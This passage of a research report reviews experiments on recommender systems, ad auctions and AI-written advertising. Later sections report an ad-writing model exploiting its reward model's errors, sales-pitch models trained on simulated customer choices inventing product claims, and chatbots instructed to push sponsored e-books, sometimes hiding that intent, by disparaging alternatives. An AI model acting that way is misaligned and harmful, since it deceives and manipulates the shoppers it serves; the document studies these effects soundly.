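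Upgrades elsewhere have had similar or somewhat larger effects. In a two-week test on NetEase Cloud Music in China, adding a new source of candidates raised listening time per session by 1.0% for songs and 1.6% for podcasts, according to *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026). The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a music recommender for smart speakers. In one test, early versions increased total listening by 2.05 to 2.45%. *Gryphon* (2026) replaced more than 15 ways of finding candidate songs with one, and listening rose by 0.25%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A new search ranking at Alibaba raised sales by 0.36% in a 41-day test, according to PPC Land's *Alibaba ranking model gains 0.36% GMV in 41-day A/B test*.

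All of these tests compared a good system with a slightly different one, so they can't show how much recommendations matter overall.

### A shop that forgets its customers

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online shopping company, on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019. The control group saw the usual home page. For the treatment group, the system ignored all personal data, including past clicks and purchases, and recommended products largely by popularity.

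In an experiment described in USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), the share of recommended products that customers clicked on fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, and purchases through the home page recommendations fell by 81%. The 81% does not include purchases made in other ways. A companion paper on the same experiment, *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (2023), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, found that many of the customers turned to the search bar.

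Yuan and colleagues calculate that extra purchases through search made up for 52.8% of the lost sales. They also report that purchases through search rose by 6.4%. If the 6.4% refers to the value of sales, as it seems to, it is possible to work out roughly how much customers spent through both routes together:

| Average sales per customer | With personal data | Without personal data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
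| Home page recommendations | 1.36 | 0.26 | −81% |
| Search | about 9.1 | about 9.7 | +6.4% |
| Both | about 10.5 | about 10.0 | about −5% |

By this calculation, personalising the home page accounted for about 5% of that day's sales through the two routes. That is still a lot of money for a company of Alibaba's size, but far less than 81%. The experiment lasted only a day, so it can't show whether customers came back for the missing items later in the week, or whether they would have given up on the home page after a month of poor suggestions.

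The experiment also provides some evidence on whether recommendations satisfy existing wants or prompt new ones. Without personal data, the home page showed 91% fewer clothes, and people looked at 9% more clothes in the search results, presumably because they had come for clothes. The home page also showed more than four times as many furniture and grocery items, and people looked at 26% more of these in the search results too. Yuan and colleagues call this demand formation, since the recommendations seem to have led people to look for things they hadn't planned to. But some of the recommendations may only have reminded people of things they already needed, such as rubbish bags, which were included in the grocery category.

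Personalisation also spread sales among more sellers. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where one of the researchers now works, the number of different products recommended on the home page fell from four million to about 280,000 without personal data, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the space. Sales from these recommendations fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading sellers. In the Netflix model, popularity rankings also concentrated viewing on a few titles.

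*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) studies a large randomised experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, in which some shoppers saw products in a personalised order and others saw the bestsellers first. The researchers report that personalisation made people search more and buy more. Extra searching could mean that shoppers were enjoying the selection or struggling to find what they wanted, so the researchers built a model of how people search to estimate how much shoppers benefited. They also used the model to infer what the ranking was optimised for, and found that it gave some weight to Wayfair's profit.

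Morozov and colleagues estimate that shoppers were still better off than they would have been with a list of bestsellers. A ranking that favours profitable sofas can serve a customer better than such a list if it matches her taste closely enough. The estimate doesn't show how much better off shoppers would be with a personalised ranking that ignored profit. Morozov and colleagues also argue that retailers generally have a reason to serve customers well, because they want repeat business. This reason is probably stronger for a shop with many competitors than for one with few.

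A smaller field experiment, which Sharma and colleagues summarise, assigned 155,000 customers of a mobile games shop to personalised or unpersonalised recommendations. The personalised ones produced more clicks and downloads, and may have raised sales by up to 3.6% compared with an earlier period without recommendations. Other changes between the two periods could account for part of that increase.

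### Why people follow recommendations

A recommendation might work just by bringing a product to mind, or it might also persuade people that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the 750 films the system ranked highest for that user into three groups. The system could recommend films from the first group. It did not recommend films from the second, but they brought some of these films to mind by asking users in surveys how good they expected them to be. The third group was a control.

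Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films, about 1.4% of the films they had only been asked about and about 3.0% of the recommended films. Being reminded of a film therefore explains only a small part of the effect, and the surveys indicate that information explains the rest. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the system's prediction. It also raised their likelihood of looking at the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, while the survey questions alone had no such effect.

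A survey question is a weaker prompt than a poster at the top of a screen, so bringing a film to mind may matter more on Netflix than it did in this experiment. The experiment also compared three groups of films, and every user had films in each group. Someone who watched a recommended film instead of a control film would therefore add to the measured effect without watching any more films than before. The results show that recommendations affect which films people watch, but not that they increase total viewing.

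*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* tested how people respond to recommendations that, unlike MovieLens's predictions, weren't honest attempts to work out what they would like. In one of its three experiments with digital songs, participants saw star ratings that looked like personal recommendations but that the researchers had assigned at random. They then decided how much they would pay for each song, and offered more for songs with more stars. Each extra star raised the amount by 10 to 15%, according to the Carlson School at the University of Minnesota, where two of the researchers worked.

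Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues had earlier run three laboratory experiments on preferences for things such as television programmes. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), they treat the influence of a displayed rating as anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to a number they have just seen. Someone who sees a rating of four and a half stars starts from that number and usually adjusts too little.

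A shop could exploit this by adding half a star to the predicted ratings of its most profitable products, without changing their order on the page. Customers might eventually notice that the predictions were too generous, but half a star is easy to miss, especially for products they buy once in ten years. The experiments show that inflated ratings could work, but not that any company uses them. They also don't cover richer forms of persuasion, such as AI-written advertisements or a chatbot's advice.

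### Recommendations that Spotify could drop

A recommendation does little for someone who already knows about the item. A fan who checks a singer's page every week will hear the new album whether or not Spotify recommends it. But a system that ranks albums by how likely a listener is to play them will tend to recommend it to this fan, because she is the person most likely to play it.

Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, tried to stop Spotify's home screen from recommending items people would have played anyway. Spotify already withheld a small fraction of recommendations at random, so it had records of what people played without them. The researchers used these records to train a model to predict how likely a person was to play each item with and without a recommendation. Spotify then recommended an item only if the person was likely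 to play it with a recommendation and unlikely to play it without one.

Spotify couldn't simply subtract the chance that someone plays an item without a recommendation from the chance that they play it after one, because it had measured the two over different periods. It counted plays within minutes or hours of a recommendation, but allowed two days for people to find an item by themselves. Suppose 6% of people who see a recommendation play the album within a few hours, and 4% of those who don't see it play the album within two days. The difference of two percentage points understates the effect, because it leaves out people who see the recommendation but first play the album the next day.

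Vlontzos and colleagues tested the rule for two weeks on millions of users. The comparison group's recommendations came from the same model but did not use the second prediction. The rule cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37% (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%), so the true effect could be zero or a small loss. Even at the low end of that range, the loss would be under 1%, which means the dropped recommendations had added very little listening.

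The experiment doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that about 93% of Spotify's recommendations bring people something they would not have found otherwise. The researchers set the cut-off for the second prediction in advance to meet a target for reducing recommendations without losing much listening, and a stricter cut-off might have removed 15% of recommendations with an equally small loss. People also presumably scroll past many of the remaining recommendations without listening, so those recommendations don't help them discover anything.

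The 93% for Spotify is also compatible with the figure of at most 25% for Amazon, because they are shares of different things. The Amazon study estimated what share of clicks the recommendations had caused, while the Spotify figure is a share of all recommendations shown, including those that people ignored.

### The estimates side by side

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
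| Amazon, Sharma and colleagues | Clicks on recommendations | Surges in visits against ordinary days | Recommendations caused at most 25% |
| Netflix model, Zielnicki and colleagues | Chance of any play in a day | Random, popular or older personalised recommendations against the current ones | −16%, −12%, −4% |
| Netflix holdback test, Aridor and colleagues | Hours watched | Two months of improvements against none | +0.37% |
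| Alibaba, Yuan and colleagues | One day's sales through the home page and search | Home page without personal data against the usual one | About −5% (−81% through the home page alone) |
| Wayfair, Morozov and colleagues | Purchases | Personalised order against bestsellers | Increase |
| MovieLens, Aridor and colleagues | Share of films watched in six months | Films open to recommendation against control films | 3.0% against 1.2% |
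| Digital songs, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* | Price people would pay | One more star, assigned at random | +10 to 15% |
| Spotify, Vlontzos and colleagues | Listening to recommended content | 7.1% fewer recommendations | −0.37%, possibly zero |

The largest effects in the table are on which item people choose or how they reach it. Effects on total viewing or buying are much smaller.

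None of these studies measured people's total spending. If personalisation adds 5% to a day's sales at Alibaba, customers may be buying more overall, or buying the same things from Alibaba instead of a rival. A retailer could not easily tell which from its own records, but a researcher with access to customers' bank statements could.

The studies also didn't measure whether people regretted what they had bought or watched. Netflix's thumbs-up ratings come closest, but a viewer can enjoy a thriller and still regret staying up to watch it. The estimate that Wayfair's shoppers benefited is based on their choices, so it would count an impulse purchase as a benefit even if the buyer later regretted it.

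Effects over several years are also unknown. The MovieLens experiment ran for six months, which is unusually long. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a review of research on recommender systems and profit, notes that most of the A/B tests it covers lasted less than three weeks. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) questions whether short-term gains reflect long-term value. The effects could grow as people form habits and stop searching for themselves, or shrink as they tire of the suggestions. A company could test this by giving a small group of customers an unpersonalised home page for two years, but it would risk losing some of them.

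## How ads are selected, and how AI writes them for clicks

Meta sells ad slots in its Facebook and Instagram feeds through automated auctions. It runs these auctions billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Advertisers choose their audiences in advance, so when someone opens a feed, the software considers the ads aimed at people like them. Instagram says it then gives each ad a "total value score" that combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total appears in the feed.

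The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, which might be to click, install an app or buy something. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a guide for advertisers, gives the formula as roughly

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

Some other guides multiply by quality instead of adding it, and Instagram's explanation names the ingredients without giving a formula.

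Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 per sale for an ad on Meta, and the software predicts a 1% chance that a certain woman will buy. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth $20 × 0.01 = $0.20. A mattress company bids $50, but her predicted chance of buying is only 0.3%, so its ad is worth $0.15 and the shoe ad wins. If Meta showed each ad to 1,000 people like her and collected the full bid for every sale, it would expect to earn $200 from the shoes and $150 from the mattresses. Meta's *Bidding overview* calls the combination of bid and probability an "effective bid".

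The quality score can change which advertisement wins. Suppose the software subtracts the equivalent of $0.08 from the shoe advertisement's score because people often hide it. The shoes then score $0.12 and the mattress wins. Meta gives up some expected revenue on this slot, but showing people advertisements they dislike may lead them to use the app less, which would leave Meta with fewer slots to sell.

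Doubling the estimated action rate helps an advertiser as much as doubling the bid. Jon Loomer (2025), who teaches companies how to advertise on Meta, says Meta now handles bidding mostly in the background, although advertisers can still set limits or a target cost per result. An advertiser who leaves the bidding to Meta can still do better by making an ad that more people respond to.

### Learning who will buy

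A conversion is the action an advertiser pays to obtain, usually a purchase or a sign-up. Meta's *Bidding* explains that advertisers can specify which events count and pay according to how many occur. Many happen on shops' own websites, where Meta can't observe them directly, so a shop typically adds tracking code that reports to Meta when a visitor looks at a product, puts it in a basket or pays. Meta then tries to match the visitor to someone who saw the ad.

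Each match becomes a training example that records the advertisement, the person and whether a purchase followed. The software learns from these examples to predict purchases, much as a feed's ranking model learns to predict likes. Someone who buys running shoes from one shop may also want another shop's fitness watch, so data from each shop can improve the predictions for others.

An advertiser comparing two versions of an advertisement will find out which gets more clicks long before finding out which sells more, because purchases are much rarer than clicks. Suppose 10,000 people see an advertisement, 3% of them click, and 2% of those who click buy something. That makes 300 clicks and six purchases. Chance alone would typically move the number of clicks by about 17, or 6%, and the number of purchases by about 2.4, or 40%.

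### Sales that would have happened anyway

The auction uses the chance that a person will buy after seeing an ad, not how much the ad raises that chance. Suppose a man who is already shopping for running shoes has a 10% chance of buying from a certain shop without the ad and 10.5% with it. A woman who has never heard of the shop has a 0.5% chance without it and 2% with it. If the shop bids $20 per sale, showing the ad is worth $2.10 for him and $0.40 for her, so the shop is much more likely to win the slot in his feed. But 1,000 showings to people like him would cause five extra sales, compared with 15 for people like her.

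Advertisers can measure the extra sales an advertisement causes with a lift experiment, an A/B test that withholds the advertisement from a randomly chosen group. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 of these experiments at Facebook. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median increase was 5%. They then estimated the same effects without the random assignment, by statistically adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. The better of their two methods gave a median of 24%, nearly five times the experimental figure, because Facebook had shown the advertisements to people who were likely to buy anyway.

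Some advertising causes almost no extra sales. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that when eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for "eBay", nearly all of the lost clicks came through the free search results instead. Ads on other searches did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers, whose purchases hardly changed.

### Shopping inside the feed

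Platforms also place products among ordinary posts, as TikTok does with videos from its shop. Pinterest has published unusually detailed evidence on when this works. When a user opens a Pin, the app shows related Pins below it, and some of the software that finds Pins to show there searches only for products. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to search for products each time a user opens a Pin.

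To train it, Pinterest set aside a small share of its traffic and looked for products in a random half of those cases. This raised the share of cases in which the user followed a product link to a shop and stayed away for more than 35 seconds from 0.59% to 0.83%, an increase of about 41%. (Hou and colleagues report 29% because they divide the difference by the higher figure.) The share in which the user saved a Pin fell from 34.87% to 33.97%. The data came disproportionately from countries and subjects with a lot of shopping, so the figures would probably be lower across the whole app.

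Hou and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop in saving. People who leave for a shop may not come back, and showing products to everyone may make the app less satisfying. Someone collecting ideas for a garden might not want to see a row of plant pots for sale under every picture.

One way to decide when to look for products is to predict how much they would increase shopping, and look only if the increase is large enough. This prediction can be unreliable because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. If the predicted chance of a useful shopping visit is 3.0% with products and 2.8% without, and each estimate has a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, the difference is 0.2 points with a typical error of about 0.4. That error is too large to determine reliably whether the products would help or hurt. Although Pinterest trained the model on the chances of shopping both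 with and without products, its main live version therefore used only the predicted chance with products.

The predictions relied heavily on users' past behaviour, including their shopping outside Pinterest, which often ranked among the three most important facts about a user. How users had arrived also mattered, since those who came from a search were more likely to be shopping than those who came from the home page.

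In an A/B test, the best version searched for products about 40% less often. Shopping visits across the site did not detectably change, while saves among related Pins rose by 1.10% and the number of sessions longer than five minutes rose by 0.46%. A more aggressive version cut product searches by up to 85%, again with no detectable change in shopping visits. Much of the earlier product placement had apparently added little shopping while interfering with other uses of the site. Because the test counted visits to shops, it can't show whether people bought as much as before.

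### From choosing messages to writing them

Until recently, the software could only choose among advertisements that people had made. A language model can write new ones, and engineers can train it on how people responded to earlier ones. Meta's engineers describe the first such system on Facebook in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025).

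The model works inside a Meta tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types a message, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop at the weekend, and the model suggests alternatives. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore these, or ask for more, and can run up to five versions of the same advertisement. Meta's delivery software then shows the best-performing versions more often.

The tool launched in November 2023 with a version of Llama 2, one of Meta's language models, that engineers had trained to imitate examples of good advertising. A larger AI model had produced the examples by rewriting real ads according to instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A second version also learned from examples that contractors had written. The training data for both versions didn't include which ads people clicked on.

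For their successor, AdLlama, the engineers used an older Meta feature that let advertisers test several texts of their own with the same picture, title and audience. When one text got a higher click-through rate (more clicks per showing), the difference had to come from the text or chance. The engineers collected about seven million pairs of texts, each of which Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times.

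They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any advertising text a score *r*. The model treats the chance that text A gets a higher click-through rate than text B as

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the observed winners as well as possible.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is low partly because luck affects which text wins. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times, the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even someone who knew the true rates would often pick the wrong winner.

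The engineers then used reinforcement learning, which here meant that the language model wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring texts more likely. The full objective was

score = r − β × drift − α × length.

Drift measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the imitation model it started as. β sets the size of the penalty for drift, and α sets the penalty for each word. Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. A plain sentence with a reward of 1.0, a drift of 1 and 20 words scores 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A breathless sentence with a reward of 1.5, a drift of 5 and 50 words scores 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training favours the plain one.

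Even with the penalties, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain amount of training while the reward kept rising, because the language model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The engineers had to pick a version from before this went too far, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

### The 10-week test

Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers between 16 February and 25 April 2024. They randomly assigned about half to AdLlama and the rest to the second imitation model. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and about 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs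 from about 0.7% to 13%, so the evidence that AdLlama did better is fairly good, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, although they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions. But the extra versions may also explain part of the gain, even if the average text was no better, because they gave Meta's delivery software a better chance of finding a good one.

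The test compared AdLlama with another AI model, so it does not show how AdLlama compares with human copywriters. Advertisers in both groups could also edit or reject the AI's suggestions, so the result measures the effect of giving them a better tool, including how they chose to use it.

More clicks also may not mean more sales. The engineers chose clicks because purchases were too rare to provide a clear signal. Suppose an advertisement shown 100,000 times gets 3,100 clicks, and 2% of those who click buy something, making 62 sales. New text then raises the clicks to 3,300. If the extra 200 people are as interested as the others, the shop makes four more sales, but if they clicked only out of curiosity, it makes none and, if it pays by the click, has paid for 200 useless visits. The experiment's results are consistent with either outcome.

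Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama once, on human-written texts. They suggest using the results of AI-written ads in further training, so that the model can try new styles and learn from the response. This would create a feedback loop like that of a recommender feed, but while a feed can only show people more of what already exists, the model could produce a style of advertising that no copywriter had thought of.

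In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let advertisers fully automate the creation and targeting of ads by the end of 2026. Google's Performance Max campaigns, which run across search, YouTube and its other services, have been able to generate headlines, descriptions and images since 2023. It is unclear how many advertisers automate the whole process, but those who do also remove the human check that was part of the AdLlama test.

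### Seven experiments in an online shop

For evidence on purchases, the best source is a set of seven experiments at a large online retail platform that sells across borders in about 20 languages. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report what happened when the platform added generative AI to different parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. They had detailed data for five of the experiments:

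| Use of AI | Comparison group | Sample | Sales | Chance of a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no help was available | 44,614 shoppers | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | Basic translation | 1,849,382 shoppers | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, if any | 4,772,937 shoppers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
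| Marketing messages sent to phones | About 2,000 human-written messages | 13,715,528 shoppers | +1.6%, may be chance | +3.0% |
| Titles for advertisements on Google | Sellers' own titles | 1,244,016 products | −4.5%, may be chance | −2.3%, may be chance |

The platform analysed the other two itself. AI agents that helped sellers contest disputed card payments raised the success rate by 15%, and live translation for customer service staff raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2%.

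The chatbot's 16.3% gain looks so large mainly because it was compared with no help at all. Further tests against human staff give a better idea of what the AI itself contributed. The chatbot alone did about as well as the staff. Shoppers who got the chatbot, with a human to take over when necessary, spent 11.5% more than those who got only humans, although the evidence for that difference is weaker.

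The two advertising uses had the least convincing effects on sales. The phone messages used nearly 2.7 million different AI-written texts to personalise advertising on a mass scale. They raised clicks by 3.1%, but so few people bought anything on a given day (about 0.16%) that even 13.7 million shoppers were too few to establish an effect on spending. Only about 40% of the AI group received AI-written messages, so the full effect could be up to two and a half times as large.

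The AI-written Google titles got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own. Fang and colleagues think the model left out keywords that shoppers search for because nobody had trained it for advertising. They think Google may have ranked the titles lower as a result. Fluent text can therefore do worse than a clumsy title that contains the words people type, such as "wireless earbuds bluetooth 5.3 noise cancelling sport".

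In the first four experiments, AI made people more likely to buy but did not detectably change how much each buyer spent. This is roughly what one would expect if the AI helped undecided shoppers decide. If it had persuaded people to add expensive extras, the amount per buyer would have risen too.

Fang and colleagues add up the gains from these four uses and arrive at about $5 per shopper per year, which is probably too high. About half of it comes from the search experiments, which ran for nine days each, in Arabic, Japanese and Polish. The company chose those languages because its existing translation handled them poorly, so shoppers using English would presumably gain less. Fang and colleagues also assume that the effects last all year and do not overlap, and that a typical shopper consults the chatbot every two months.

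The platform evidently expects to profit from generative AI, as it had more than 60 uses for it by 2025, up from a handful in 2023. Two of the five researchers consulted for the company during the project and a third worked there, but the published results include the failure on Google.

### Better information or better persuasion

A sale looks the same in the records whether a shopper bought a coat because an AI-written description told her it was waterproof or because the description made an ordinary coat sound glamorous. The experiments compared shoppers who had the AI with shoppers who didn't, and the AI changed the facts given, the style and the amount of text at once. The platform also withheld the chatbot's conversations for privacy reasons, so Fang and colleagues couldn't check what the chatbot had told people.

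Some of the evidence suggests that AI raises sales by informing shoppers. Among products with descriptions in English, adding AI-written text raised sales by 6.5% where the original description had fewer than 50 words, and had no detectable effect where it was longer. If the gain came mainly from glamorous wording, products with long, dull descriptions should have benefited too. The search experiments are even clearer evidence, because the AI changed which products people found without rewriting anything they read.

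Returns and ratings also suggest that the AI-written text didn't mislead customers. Returns fell by 3.9% with the AI-written descriptions and by 11.4% in the group assigned to the AI-written phone messages, and none of the experiments with data on returns and ratings found a detectable worsening of either. Both are imperfect measures of regret, however. The average buyer in the description experiment spent less than $12, and many people would rather keep a disappointing $12 purchase than post it back to another country. Ratings come only from buyers who choose to leave them.

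The effects were larger for less experienced shoppers, especially those who had bought little on the platform in the previous month. This fits both explanations. These shoppers know less about the products and how to search for them, so they have more to gain from help. They also have less experience in judging which sales talk to ignore.

A better experiment would split shoppers into four groups. The first would see the original description, the second the same description with the missing facts added in plain words, the third the original facts in more persuasive prose, and the fourth a description with both changes. If most of the extra sales came from the plain facts, shoppers would have good reason to welcome the AI. Asking buyers a month later whether they would make the same purchase again would also identify some who regretted it but didn't return it.

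### Advertisements written for a personality

AI makes it cheap to write a different advertisement for every kind of person, but tailoring them may matter less than writing one good advertisement for everybody. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *LLM-Generated Ads*, using advertisements for an imaginary phone.

In the first study, 400 Americans saw one-line advertisements aimed at people high in openness, who tend to like new ideas, or high in neuroticism, who tend to worry. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written some of them, and people had written the others for an earlier study. When participants chose among all four advertisements, they picked the AI-written ones 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. Matching the AI's message to the reader helped with openness. People high in that trait rated their likelihood of buying at 4.14 out of 5, compared with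 3.69 for others who saw the same advertisement. It did not help with neuroticism, perhaps because reminding anxious people of their worries puts them off.

The second study dropped personalisation and asked 800 people to choose between one human-made and one AI-made advertisement, each with its own picture. The AI's was preferred by 59.1%. The AI's ads did best with appeals to expert authority (63.0%) and to the product's popularity (62.5%), and roughly tied with the human-made ones when the message was that time was running out (51.5%).

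The 59.1% is weaker evidence than the sample of 800 participants might suggest. The study compared only four AI advertisements with four human ones, one pair for each type of appeal, so the result may reflect those pairs more than AI and human advertising in general. One of the researchers also picked each AI advertisement from the output of three models. A fairer test would use dozens of pairs and choose the human advertisements in the same way.

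Participants then guessed which advertisement AI had made, and 58.4% got it right. Those who guessed right had been evenly split over which advertisement they preferred, while 71.5% of those who guessed wrong had preferred the AI's. Meguellati and colleagues conclude that recognising AI puts people off. But participants chose their favourite before anyone mentioned AI, so some may have assumed that AI made the advertisement they liked less.

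Participants in both studies could not buy the phone, so the results show only the preferences they stated after a single viewing. The results still suggest that companies can benefit from AI-written advertising without a psychological profile of each customer, and that it may be enough for the AI to write generally competent ads at almost no cost per ad.

### Training on sales can reward false claims

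A model trained on customers' choices can learn to make false claims if those claims win customers. El and Zou (2025) looked for this in a simulation in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from descriptions of real electronics on Amazon. For each product, a third AI model played 20 customers with different personalities, who each compared two pitches and picked one.

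One training method taught the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. The other did the same but also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. The trained models then wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and another AI model looked for claims that the product descriptions did not support.

| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Pitches with misrepresentation |
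|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In one example, the untrained model's sales pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After the first kind of training, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials". After the second, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

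The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are wins in a simulated comparison. The 14.0% rise is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The detector's results varied by more than that between runs. When the researchers ran it three times on the untrained Llama's pitches, it flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of them.

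El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and similar facts. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, which is more convincing than that single comparison. The largest rise in percentage points was from 2.44% to 3.58%. But the deception may not have won the customers. With the original audience, Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more often, so the false claims could be a side effect of training a model to sound enthusiastic.

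Real people also said the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Neither they nor the simulated customers could discover that a case described as silicone was really hard plastic. A shop's customers find out when the parcel arrives, so training on returns as well as sales should discourage at least the false claims that buyers can check.

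AdLlama's reward had no such correction, because people click before they have seen the product. Its engineers report no measure of whether the texts were accurate. The advertisers who approved the texts knew their products and had some reason to remove false claims, which could lead to complaints, refunds or legal trouble. A company that lets the software write and publish thousands of advertisements without review loses that safeguard.

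### Feeds of AI-generated video

Platforms could also use AI to generate the posts in a feed, as they have begun to do with ads, instead of only selecting them. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app in which users made such videos and scrolled through other people's. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. There are few reliable figures on how long people watch these feeds, and novelty probably explains some of the early interest.

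In both, people typed prompts to generate the videos, and a recommender system then ranked the results in the usual way. A platform could also train the video generator on viewing data, much as Meta trained AdLlama on clicks. The generator would have far more feedback to learn from than AdLlama did, because every video someone watches or skips provides a viewing time, while about 97% of ad showings in the AdLlama test ended without a click.

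## Chatbots that recommend products

Shoppers can tell a chatbot what they want, while a feed has to infer it from what they have watched and clicked. A shopper might ask for a waterproof coat under $60, delivered by Friday, for a six-year-old who hates hoods. Her viewing history would not have revealed the child's dislike of hoods. Such details should make it easier to match shoppers with useful products, which may help explain why shoppers spent more when the retailer studied by Fang and colleagues gave them a chatbot.

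A chatbot recommends products in its own words, usually giving a few options and reasons for choosing between them. An advertisement in a feed has its own slot, and the user can scroll past it, but a chatbot can mix advice and promotion in the same sentence. "The cheaper coat is fine for drizzle, but the other one will last" could be an honest comparison or the result of an instruction to sell the more expensive coat, and the user couldn't tell which from the wording. If the user objects to the price, the chatbot can also answer the objection.

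*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as the causal effect of a commercial intervention on the chance that a product is recommended or chosen. Researchers who control the chatbot can measure this effect, but a user can't because she sees only one answer.

### Choosing an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software treated a random fifth of the titles it displayed as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

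About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
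| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and people using the search page did not pick one detectably more often. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which may be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points. With the neutral chatbot, 73.2% of people chose an unsponsored book, so the instruction redirected nearly half of them to a sponsored one (34.4/73.2 ≈ 47%). The five models did not differ detectably.

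The transcripts show some of the reasons. When told to persuade, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They almost always praised the sponsored book highly and often linked it to something the reader had said. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. They rarely made outright false claims.

Readers whose chatbot gave more caveats about the unsponsored books were more likely to choose a sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people more by criticising the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. The models adapted them to each reader, and some readers may have been easier both to write caveats for and to persuade. The models also praised nearly every sponsored book highly, so there was too little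 variation to measure the effect of praise. If the conclusion is right, checking a chatbot's facts could miss its bias, because a lukewarm description of a good book needn't contain an error.

### Labels, detection and the $1 offer

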